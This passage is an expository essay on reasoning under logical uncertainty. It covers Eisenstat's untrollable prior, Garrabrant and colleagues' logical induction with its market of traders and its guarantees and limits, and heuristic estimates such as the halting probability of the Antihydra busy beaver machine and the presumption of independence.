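Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, found a related problem that also affects uncomputable credences. He takes a sentence s that a theory does not settle and adds a series of axioms of the form "if s, then r", choosing each r so that the new axiom at least halves the odds of s without settling it. The resulting theory still does not settle s, but coherent credences conditional on it must give s credence 0, unless they were certain about s at the start. János Kramár objected in a comment that a program probably cannot list the axioms of this theory, and that a good reasoner need not be able to condition on such a set.

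The trouble arises partly because the reasoner ignores how the theorems were chosen. Demski compares this to estimating the colours in a ball pit from balls that someone else picked out to show us. If we knew they were looking for red balls, a run of red ones would tell us little. The reasoner might also mislead itself without an adversary, if its own proof search happened to produce many implications that count against A.

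### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids endless swings. As in Demski's prior, we draw sentences one at a time from a fixed probability distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive chance, and keep those that do not contradict those already kept. But we check only for contradictions in the use of "and", "or" and "not". A program can always detect these, so it can calculate the credences to any accuracy.

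The difference is that the reasoner treats the random sequence as a model of the order in which it will learn theorems. When it learns "if A, then B" as its eighth theorem, it conditions on "the eighth sentence in the sequence is 'if A, then B'", not just on the implication. However many implications it has already learned, A still has a chance of at least μ(A) of being the next sentence in the sequence, unless the earlier sentences rule it out. The credence in A therefore never falls below μ(A) until the learned theorems settle A. The same argument applied to not A keeps the credence in A from rising above 1 − μ(not A) until then.

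The credences also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually learns, not on their order. To see why, we can choose a large finite set of sentences, including A, so that after some stage A or its negation will almost certainly come up in the random sequence before any unsettled sentence outside the set. The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some stage the reasoner has ruled out every combination that it ever will. Later theorems can then change the credence in A only slightly. If the reasoner eventually learns every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent relative to PA.

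The bounds may offer little protection before the limit. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the argument, points out that the probabilities in μ sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a probability above any given level (fewer than 1,000 above 0.001, for example). For almost all the rest, the bounds allow the credence to swing from below 0.001 to above 0.999 before it settles.

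The reasoner also never learns that someone is choosing its theorems. After a thousand implications that all count against A, it still expects the next sentence to be drawn from μ.

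## What does logical induction guarantee, and where do its guarantees stop?

The standard betting argument for the probability axioms requires logical omniscience. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a weaker standard. The reasoner may lose some money, but no betting strategy that a fast program can carry out may earn unlimited profits from it at limited risk. The paper proves that computable credences can meet this standard. Any credences that meet it are coherent in the limit and often become accurate about theorems long before a proof is available.

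### Prices, traders and exploitation

We can picture a market that opens once a day. Each day, a program called the deductive process releases some theorems of a theory, here PA. For example, on day n it might release every theorem with a PA-proof of at most n characters.

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence in φ. We write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n.

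A trader is a program that writes an order for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The order is a formula that can refer to prices from that day and earlier days. For instance, a trader can buy the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sell the more expensive one, in proportion to the difference in price. This makes money whatever φ means. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price never makes the order jump.

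We value shares in sentences that are still open by using plausible worlds. A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes all the theorems released so far true. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

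A trader can profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in total. Once the process has released "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

### How the prices are computed

The orders depend on the prices, and the prices have to anticipate the orders. The algorithm breaks this circle with a fixed point.

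We start with a single trader. Given any prices, we raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't profit in any world. For example, if the trader buys 0.7 − p shares at a price of p dollars, the fixed point is 70 cents, where it buys nothing.

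The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader then gains less than one dollar over all days.

To deal with every efficient trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one:

1. List all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and cut off any program that exceeds its limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list.
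2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a version that scales down its orders so that it never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. Add up the orders of all these versions, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the version of trader k with budget b. Trader k joins on day k, so the program can compute each day's total.
4. Set the day's prices against this combined trader by the fixed-point method.

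The weighted budgets add up to 2 dollars, so the other versions can never cancel more than 2 dollars of one version's gains. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too. But the combined trader never gains more than a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices to handle sentences about the prices themselves. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If traders could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, no price would be stable. With continuous orders a stable price exists, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. PA eventually settles each χₙ, and its price then moves to $0 or $1. This is consistent with the earlier result that any computable credences are badly wrong about some sentence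 that PA settles. A logical inductor also makes such errors, but it later corrects them.

### A trade against underpriced theorems

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". PA can prove each φₙ by tracing the program's run on input n, but that run may take an enormous number of steps, even though φₙ itself can be written down very quickly.

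Suppose also that, for infinitely many n, the price of φₙ on day n is 90 cents. A trader can buy one share on such a day, hold it until the deductive process has output enough to prove the sentence, and then wait for the next such day. The table shows what happens to the trader's first two purchases.

| Event | Total spent | Value of shares in the worst plausible world | Net worth in that world |
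|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first share | $0.90 | $0 | −$0.90 |
| Proof of the first sentence appears | $0.90 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Buys the second share | $1.80 | $1 | −$0.80 |
| Proof of the second sentence appears | $1.80 | $2 | $0.20 |

After a thousand purchases, each followed by a proof, the trader is 100 dollars ahead and has never risked more than 90 cents. A logical inductor cannot keep offering this price, because the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any price a fixed amount below a dollar, so Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1.

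A legitimate trader has to be continuous and fast. To be continuous, it can buy a whole share at 90 cents or below, a fraction of a share between 90 and 95 cents, and nothing at 95 cents or above, while keeping its unsettled holdings to at most one share in total. Checking whether the released theorems settle an old sentence may take more than a day's allotted computation. To be fast, the trader can spread the check over several days and treat the share as unsettled until the check ends.

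Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction. If a program can write the nth theorem in a sequence, φₙ, in time polynomial in n, then a logical inductor's credence in φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, and its credences in a similar sequence of refutable sentences approach 0. The proofs can be arbitrarily long. For large n, the credence in φₙ is close to 1 on day n even if the proof appears only on day 2^(2^n).

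The trade sets no deadline for the prices to improve. If the first proof takes 10^100 days, this trader holds its one share until then and passes up every other bargain. It still makes unlimited profits, because the market never closes.

### Calibration and learned frequencies

Provability induction requires a sequence whose answers are all the same. For sequences with mixed answers, we can ask whether the credences match the proportion of true sentences. The results on this question apply to sequences in which PA settles every sentence.

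Suppose that the credence in the day's sentence is close to 0.8 on infinitely many days. If the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, its limit is about 0.8. If the proportion does not converge, it still comes close to 0.8 infinitely often.

Credences can be good despite such swings. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on. All the sentences in a group have the same truth value, which depends on whether some remote digit of π is even. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 1/2. But each group is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so most of the sentences so far are true after a true group and false after a false one.

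A forecaster can also fake calibration. If its "80 per cent" predictions have come true too rarely, it can raise their success rate by assigning 80 per cent to a few obvious truths. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about any subsequence selected by an efficient rule, even one that uses the inductor's credences. If the average difference between credence and truth on that subsequence converges, it converges to 0. It always converges to 0 when the selected sentences are far enough apart for an efficient program to learn each answer before the next prediction is due.

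"Logical Induction" proves a theorem on frequencies for sequences that look random to the inductor. Suppose PA proves or disproves every sentence in a sequence, and the proportion of true sentences among those picked by any efficient selection rule, including rules that use the inductor's prices, approaches p. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n, also approaches p.

The digits of π are the standard example. But a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so traders would push the credence in "the nth digit is a 7" towards 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which outgrows a tower of n exponents. The sentence about this digit is still short, but the digit is far beyond what any trader can compute on day n. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7s are unusually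 common or rare, the credence that this digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent, and stays near there until computation begins to settle the question.

Nobody has proved that the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, so the 10 per cent figure depends on assuming that they are. If they are, logical induction rules out continuing to give 7 a credence of 0.91 at one such position after another, a pattern that Gaifman's limited coherence allowed.

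PA must settle the sentences because the proof relies on bets that pay out. If the price of φₙ stayed below p, a trader could profit by buying shares, since a proportion p of them would turn out to be worth a dollar. As PA settled each sentence, the trader could put its stake into a new one. If PA never settles a sentence, some plausible world always makes the share worthless, so a trader with a limited budget may never be able to bet again.

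We can't drop this condition from the theorem. If every question in the family is "Is PA consistent?", then every answer is yes, so all the sentences that any selection rule picks are true. But the credence does not approach 1.

### Sentences that the theory never settles

A logical inductor's credence in every sentence φ converges to a limit, written P∞(φ), whether or not PA settles φ. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one, without waiting for a proof. The logical induction criterion rules out such unlimited profit. So a person who uses a computable rule to choose the order in which a logical inductor learns theorems cannot make its credence in a sentence swing forever.

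The limiting prices are coherent relative to PA. For example, if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, a trader could profit from any lasting gap between the price of "φ or ψ" and the sum of the prices of φ and ψ, even if PA neither proves nor disproves any of the three sentences.

If PA does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is greater than 0. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting more and more shares while spending no more than a dollar in total. Since PA does not refute φ, every day there is a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth a dollar. The trader's gains in those worlds would therefore have no limit. A similar argument, using a trader that sells at prices close to a dollar, shows that P∞(φ) is less than 1 if PA does not prove φ.

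Every sentence independent of PA, including "PA is consistent", has a limiting credence strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a trader that may never receive a payout. Anyone who thinks that only bets with a real payout should constrain credences therefore has less reason to accept this result than to accept provability induction.

The result also does not constrain the credences on any particular day. If we take a logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to 0, it is still a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days cannot give a trader unlimited profits.

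A sentence's complexity limits how extreme its final credence can be. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that

- P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−K(φ)) if PA does not refute φ, and
- P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−K(φ)) if PA does not prove φ,

where K again refers to self-delimiting programs. A sentence with a 30-bit program must therefore have a limiting credence of at least C divided by about a billion. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it says little about any particular sentence.

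A separate theorem covers whole theories. If a program can list a set of axioms that is consistent with PA, then the limiting credence in the conjunction of the first n axioms stays above some fixed positive number for every n. This does not follow from a positive credence in each axiom. If infinitely many axioms each had an independent credence of 1/2, the credence in the first n together would be 2^(−n), which approaches 0.

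In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues explain that keeping limiting probabilities away from 0 and 1 lets us condition on sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Conditioning a logical inductor over PA on "PA is consistent" gives a logical inductor over the stronger theory, with the same guarantees. A reasoner can therefore adopt a new axiom without starting again, but the theorems don't specify which axioms to adopt.

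### Domination of the universal semimeasure

Logical inductors can also predict sequences of observations. Suppose we add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each standing for a yes-or-no fact, and add no axioms about them. For a string of bits σ, let P∞(σ) be the inductor's limiting credence that the sequence of facts begins with σ.

The usual standard of comparison is the universal semimeasure M from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Roughly, M(σ) is the chance that a universal machine fed coin flips prints output that begins with σ. M therefore assigns a relatively high value to a sequence that a short program can generate.

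Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞(σ) is greater than a fixed positive constant times M(σ) for every σ. The limiting credences therefore predict any sequence at least as well as M, up to a fixed number of bits of log loss. The reverse does not hold, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode completions of PA, while M gives this set probability 0. The result for M is in line with Jockusch and Soare's theorem that a program using coin flips almost never produces a completion. P∞ can give the set positive probability because it is only limit computable, whereas a program can approximate M from below.

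The theorem requires symbols that the theory does not mention. It doesn't apply directly to the digits of Ω, because PA proves many facts that connect those digits with one another and with halting programs.

### Programs that never halt

Suppose a fast program lists programs that all halt, however long they take. PA proves each statement "program pₙ halts", so by provability induction a logical inductor's credence in that statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the list instead contains programs that PA proves never halt, the credence on day n that pₙ halts approaches 0.

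Now suppose that none of the programs pₙ halts, but PA may be unable to prove this. Let f be any computable function, such as 10^(10^n). The credence on day n in "pₙ halts within f(n) steps" still approaches 0. PA can refute each of these sentences with a proof that writes out the first f(n) steps of pₙ, so provability induction applies. The sentence can include a definition of f, so writing it doesn't require calculating f(n).

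R, the program that searches PA for a theorem about itself, never halts, but PA cannot prove this. The limiting credence in "R halts", with no limit on the number of steps, is therefore positive. Suppose it is 0.2. For any particular number k, the limiting credence that R halts within k steps is 0, so the whole 0.2 belongs to completions of PA in which R halts after a number of steps larger than every ordinary number.

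This makes the doubt harmless for some purposes, such as predicting whether R will halt before we run out of computing time, where the inductor's answer approaches a confident no. But the inductor stays permanently unsure whether R ever halts, and the theorems put no useful upper bound on the 0.2.

The same pattern holds for programs that search for contradictions. Let Cₙ search all PA-proofs of up to 10^(10^n) symbols for a contradiction and loop forever if it finds none. By Friedman's bound, any PA-proof that Cₙ never halts is enormously long, but the credence on day n that Cₙ never halts still approaches 1 as n grows. For the program that searches *all* PA-proofs, the credence that it never halts converges to a number below 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that this number need not be high.

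A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would also give high credence to these bounded claims, but a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories before their contradictions are found. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is far too long to find by day n.

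The same results apply to busy beaver values. For any computable f, BB(n) is greater than f(n) once n is large enough, and PA can prove each of these inequalities by verifying the run of an n-state machine that halts after more than f(n) steps. The credence on day n that BB(n) is greater than f(n) therefore approaches 1, although PA can prove the exact value of BB(n) for only finitely many n.

### The digits of Ω

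Let φₙ be the sentence "the nth binary digit of Ω is 1". PA proves or refutes φₙ for only finitely many n, so the theorem on frequencies does not apply.

Several of the general results do apply to these digits. The credence in each φₙ converges, and if PA does not settle the digit, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. PA proves that each digit is either 0 or 1 and not both, so for large n, the credences on day n in the two values of the nth digit add up to nearly 1.

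These results alone would allow credences far from 1/2. A self-delimiting program can print φₙ using about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant. For the millionth digit, this is about 29 bits plus the constant, so the lower bound on the limiting credence is an unknown constant times roughly one in 500 million. The bound falls towards 0 as n grows.

But PA can prove facts about large groups of digits, which is enough to adapt the argument about frequencies. Suppose the price of φₙ on day n were above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could pick some of these days and sell one share of φₙ on each, and a program could list the positions of the corresponding digits.

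If too many of those digits were 1s, we could compress an initial stretch of Ω. Strings in which at least 55 per cent of the bits are 1s are rare enough to be shortened by about 0.7 per cent. For 100,000 digits this saves roughly 700 bits, many more than we need to state the number of digits. But the first N digits of Ω are incompressible up to a constant, and PA proves this for any ordinary universal machine. So there is a constant d such that, for every m, PA proves that at most 0.55m + d of the first m digits sold are 1s. Each proof rules out the finitely many strings with more 1s by checking the short programs that print their compressed forms.

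After m sales the trader has received at least 0.60m dollars and owes at most 0.55m + d, so it is ahead by at least 0.05m − d dollars in every world consistent with PA. Before each new sale, it waits until the released theorems guarantee this lower bound for all its earlier sales, so it never risks more than d + 1 dollars, while its profits grow without limit. The trader's program has to contain d, but that takes only about log d bits, so a large enough d works.

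With the same smoothing as before, this trader is efficient and exploits the market, so the price cannot be above 60 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for any figure above 50 cents, and for any figure below 50 cents with a trader that buys instead of selling. The credence on day n that the nth digit of Ω is 1 therefore approaches 1/2. This holds even if no released theorem ever settles any of the digits that the trader sold.

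On these digits, no computable forecaster can do better than a credence of 1/2 by more than a constant number of bits, so a logical inductor approaches the best available forecast. But the argument concerns a new digit each day. The credence in any one digit can move away from 1/2 on later days, and the argument does not determine where it ends up.

The guarantee comes from Ω's randomness, which PA can prove, not from PA settling only finitely many of its digits. If every question in a family is whether PA is consistent, PA settles none of them, and the credence converges to a number that depends on the inductor. For an arbitrary family that PA rarely settles, a trader can correct the prices only if some fact about groups of instances is provable.

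### No computable rate of convergence

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem φ and margin ε, a day after which the credence in φ stays above 1 − ε.

No computable function f(φ, ε) can give, for every theorem φ of PA and every margin ε > 0, a day after which a logical inductor's credence in φ stays above 1 − ε. If such a function existed, we could decide whether PA proves any given sentence φ by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ, and the other looks for a margin ε and a day later than f(φ, ε) on which the credence in φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting credence is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. No program can decide what PA proves, so f cannot exist.

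This applies to every logical inductor. Useful bounds may still exist for special classes of theorems, such as those with short proofs, but the general criterion cannot supply them, because we can change the credences on the first billion days to anything we like and still have a logical inductor. So if all we know about a credence of 0.9 on day 1,000 is that it came from a logical inductor, we have no guarantee that it is accurate.

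The published algorithm is also extremely slow. Each day it searches through lists of rational prices by brute force, and it checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the combined order. An order with 100 sentences has 2^100 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which is uncomputable but has influenced practical methods that combine many predictors.

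*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, credits logical inductors with avoiding a mistake common in earlier models, which treat the output of a deterministic computation as a random event. But it notes that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can achieve, and no usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. With such estimates, we could use the theory to predict how actual reasoners perform.

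### From credences to choices

A logical inductor assigns credences to all sentences, but it does not determine which sentences are worth thinking about or what to do. Savage's bettor must decide whether a remote digit of π is worth computing, and so also needs a theory of choice.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops an account of rational choice that doesn't assume logical omniscience. The agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which specifies what to choose and predicts the reward for choosing it. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards hold up. For example, suppose the agent is repeatedly offered bets that cost 5 cents and pay a dollar if some remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis might be that accepting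 every such bet yields a profit on average. The agent can check this against its winnings without first forming a view about each digit.

The approach also covers environments that contain a description of the agent, where assuming omniscience leads to contradictions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem (a type of game theory result about repeated play) that describes the strategies several such agents can settle into when they interact.

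This criterion depends even more on feedback than logical induction does, because it judges hypotheses by the rewards they bring. In logical induction, a trader's shares in an unsettled digit of Ω have a value in each plausible world, and theorems about groups of digits can restrict those values. But under this criterion, a bet that pays only when someone proves the digit's value never pays, so the agent can't use it to test a hypothesis about the digit.

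*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, still treats logical induction as a leading proposal for how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. The question arises there from programs such as FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Versions with limited computation only distinguish whether they find a proof in time, so they treat a very likely statement the same as a very unlikely one if they find a proof of neither. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents results on what computable inductive logics cannot achieve.

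## Can a heuristic estimate justify confidence without proof?

A logical inductor's guarantees are about its eventual behavior, but mathematicians are often confident about a single unproved statement now. Much of that confidence comes from heuristic estimates, which are credences derived without proof from a probabilistic model of a deterministic process. Antihydra, one of the Turing machines whose halting must be settled to determine BB(6), is a good example because we can work out its model in full.

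### The Antihydra machine

According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, mxdys noticed the machine's irregular behaviour in June 2024, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found a simple description of it. The machine keeps track of a number h, which starts at 8, and a counter, which starts at 0. It repeats three instructions:

1. If h is even, add 2 to the counter. If h is odd, subtract 1.
2. If the counter is −1, halt.
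3. Replace h by h plus half of h, rounded down.

| Step | h | Parity | Counter | Next h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Even | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | Even | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | Even | 6 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | Odd | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | Even | 7 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | Even | 9 | 90 |

The counter is twice the number of even values so far, minus the number of odd values. Antihydra therefore halts only if there are at some point more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

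Suppose each parity is decided by a fair coin flip. Let r be the chance that the counter ever falls below its current value. The counter falls only one unit at a time, so to get from n to −1 it has to reach a new low n + 1 times, which has probability r^(n+1).

We can find r by considering the next flip. Half the time, the counter falls by 1 immediately. The other half, it rises by 2 and then needs a net fall of 3, which has probability r³. So r = 1/2 + r³/2, or (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0. The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, which is about 0.618. Since the counter gains half a unit per flip on average, it has some chance of never falling below its current value, so r must be less than 1. The chance of ever halting from a counter value of n is therefore ((√5 − 1)/2)^(n+1).

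When the counter starts at 0, this gives a 62 per cent chance of halting. After the six steps in the table, the counter is 9 and the chance is about 0.8 per cent. BusyBeaverWiki reports a simulation of 2^38 steps, or about 275 billion, which took the counter past 2^37. From there, the estimated chance of halting is below 10^−28,000,000,000. Blanchard and colleagues quote a weaker bound from the same model, 10^−200,000,000.

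By the end of the simulation, h has about 160 billion binary digits. BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, a review of the community's work in 2025, credits the run to a contributor called apgoucher. The next t parities depend only on the last t binary digits of h, so a program can work them out from those digits and then update all the other digits with one large multiplication. The main obstacle to going further is the memory needed to store h.

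### Are the parities like coin flips?

Nobody has proved that Antihydra's parities behave like fair coin flips. But if we pick the starting value at random from 2^t consecutive integers, the first t parities do behave exactly like fair coin flips, because each possible sequence of t parities comes from exactly one of those starting values. With t = 2, for example, 8 gives even, even; 9 gives odd, odd; 10 gives even, odd; and 11 gives odd, even.

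But Antihydra starts from 8, and we can't infer what happens to 8 from an average over starting values. If h started at 1, for instance, it would stay at 1 and always be odd.

The question about 8 is closely related to an older problem. Subtracting 1 from each h gives 7, 11, 17, 26, 39 and so on, where each number is 3/2 times the one before, rounded up. By a theorem of Andrew Odlyzko and Herbert Wilf, the term after n steps is K × (3/2)^n rounded down, for some constant K. So h is odd exactly when the fractional part of (K/2) × (3/2)^n is below 1/2.

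In 1968, Kurt Mahler asked whether there is a positive number ξ for which the fractional part of ξ × (3/2)^n is below 1/2 for every n. The question is still open. Mahler's condition is more extreme than Antihydra's, which only requires more than two thirds of the fractional parts up to some point to be below 1/2. But mathematicians know too little about these fractional parts to rule out either.

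A proof that the fractional parts are evenly spread between 0 and 1 would show that half of the values are even in the long run. The proof would still have to establish how soon the proportions settle, because a large excess of odd values could come first.

### Similar machines

In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Brubaker credits John Conway with the word "probviously" for claims that seem obvious from probabilistic reasoning but that nobody can prove. BusyBeaverWiki lists nine six-state machines, or groups of machines, that probviously never halt and ten that probviously halt. Under a probabilistic model, one other machine has about a 3/5 chance of settling into a repeating pattern and a 2/5 chance of halting.

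People have also built machines to test particular conjectures. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* includes one with 15 states that halts if and only if some power of 2 beyond 2^8 has no 2 in its base-3 digits. (2^8 is 100111 in base 3.) If each digit has a 2/3 chance of not being 2, the expected number of such powers is about 0.4 beyond 2^8 but below 10^−110 beyond 2^1000. Finding none among the first thousand powers would therefore greatly strengthen the case for the conjecture, because almost all the expected exceptions fall in that range.

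A model of this kind can mislead when we apply it to a machine that someone chose for its behaviour. The five-state champion halts when a number leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. Brubaker points out that we would expect this to take about three tries, but the champion halts on the fifteenth. Under the model, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 290. The long run is unsurprising, because researchers chose the champion from millions of machines for running longest.

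Selection of this kind can't explain away the estimate for Antihydra. There are fewer than 10^17 six-state tables, so even choosing the luckiest machine among them would hardly affect a chance of 10^−28,000,000,000.

### Programs that have run for a long time

The estimate for Antihydra depends on the machine's rule. A more general argument would use only how long a program has been running. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* proves that for any N and k, we can compute a time T such that an N-bit program still running at time T has less than a 2^−k chance of ever halting.

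This is consistent with Turing's theorem because the chance is an average over two random choices. We pick a program from all those of N bits and a time from a computable distribution fixed in advance. Every such distribution gives little weight to very late times, so a program that halts after 10^(10^100) steps hardly affects the average. If the times after T have a total weight below 2^−k, then the chance of picking a program and a later time at which it halts is also below 2^−k, whatever the programs do.

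We might prefer to pick only the program at random and ask what share of N-bit programs halt after time T. No computable T can make this share less than 2^−k for every N and k. If one did, we could take k = N + 1. Each program makes up a share of 2^−N, so a share below 2^−(N+1) would mean that no N-bit program halts after T. We could then decide the halting problem by running every program until time T.

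Calude and Stay defend their averages by arguing that late halting times are unusual numbers. If a program of N bits halts after t steps, a slightly longer program can print t, so t has a short description. Most numbers beyond roughly 2^(2N) have no description that short, so possible halting times become increasingly rare among them. But simple counting also shows this, because 2^N programs have at most 2^N halting times between them. And any program that halts does so at a single time, so we can't infer from the rarity of such times whether a given program halts.

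*Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) applies the result to waiting times in automated theorem proving. But people do not pick programs or conjectures at random. They write a program to look for a particular counterexample, or, as with Antihydra, they study a machine because it is still running.

Calude and Stay acknowledge two further problems with testing a single conjecture. First, the threshold depends on the choice of universal machine. We could build a machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, which would make the threshold misleadingly small. Second, on a natural machine the threshold is far too large to reach in practice. Their program for Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, which puts the threshold at around 2^7,000 steps.

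### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study the kind of reasoning behind the estimate for Antihydra. Suppose we have estimates for the chances of A and B but know nothing about how they are related. The presumption of independence is to estimate the chance of both by multiplying the two chances, and to revise the answer if we later notice a connection. Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating essentially the same principle in 2012.

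The main example is the twin prime conjecture. A number near x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime, so if we treat x and x + 2 as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for x up to a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs of twin primes.

But the two events are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for divisibility by 3, 5 and other odd primes reduces that chance somewhat. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32 per cent, to 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

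Since the expected number of pairs grows without limit, the model gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. The same argument applied to x and x + 1 also gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate the uncertainty due to chance, which the model's probabilities describe, from the possibility that someone will find a connection that overturns the model.

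The figure of 10^−28,000,000,000 for Antihydra assumes that the parities behave like coin flips. A sensible credence that Antihydra halts must be much higher, because the parities may have a hidden pattern, and we have no way to calculate how likely that is. The simulation is some evidence against such a pattern, because the counter after 2^38 steps was close to the 2^37 expected from coin flips. Only certain patterns would make Antihydra halt, since the counter would still rise if 55 per cent of the later values were odd.

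Christiano and colleagues want a precise method for making such estimates. They define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They want its guesses to add up correctly, take account of proofs and ignore irrelevant arguments, among other requirements, but they know of no estimator that meets them all.

Assuming independence can give a wrong estimate even for a small circuit. In one example, a circuit of logic gates has three random input bits. Treating all its gates as independent gives a 30/64 chance that it outputs 1, but the true chance is 1/4. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

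A logical inductor does not solve the problem either. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would not raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture just because someone gave it the argument above. It would learn to rely on such arguments only after they had led to good predictions.

Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of them. But they warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, it is hard to check how often equally plausible arguments would support false claims.

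Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, examines which properties an estimator for circuits can have. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some kind of circuit were usually too high, it should already have lowered them.

### Conway's unsettleable problems

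Conway's 1972 undecidability theorem covers a family of Collatz-like questions. In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013), Conway argued that some particular, very simple questions of this kind probably have true answers that nobody can prove.

One of his examples replaces an even number n by 3n/2 and an odd n by the whole number nearest to 3n/4. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Does the sequence ever return to 8? Every number has exactly one predecessor, so if the sequence does not return to 8, it never repeats a value and grows without limit.

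An even step followed by an odd one multiplies the number by about 9/8. If even and odd values are equally common, the sequence therefore tends to grow, and a return to 8 becomes less and less likely. Conway argued that the claim may be true only because of this statistical tendency, in which case it may have no proof. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar suggestion about the claim that reversing the decimal digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never gives 5, 25, 125 or any higher power of 5.

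This is a plausible guess rather than a theorem about any particular sequence. A claim with a good statistical argument can also have a proof, as Fermat's last theorem does. The theorem states that for exponents above 2, two positive perfect powers never add up to a third power with the same exponent. Christiano and colleagues describe how, in 1971, Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam replaced the perfect powers with random sets of similar density and found that the corresponding claim would almost certainly be true. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994 with methods unrelated to the random model.

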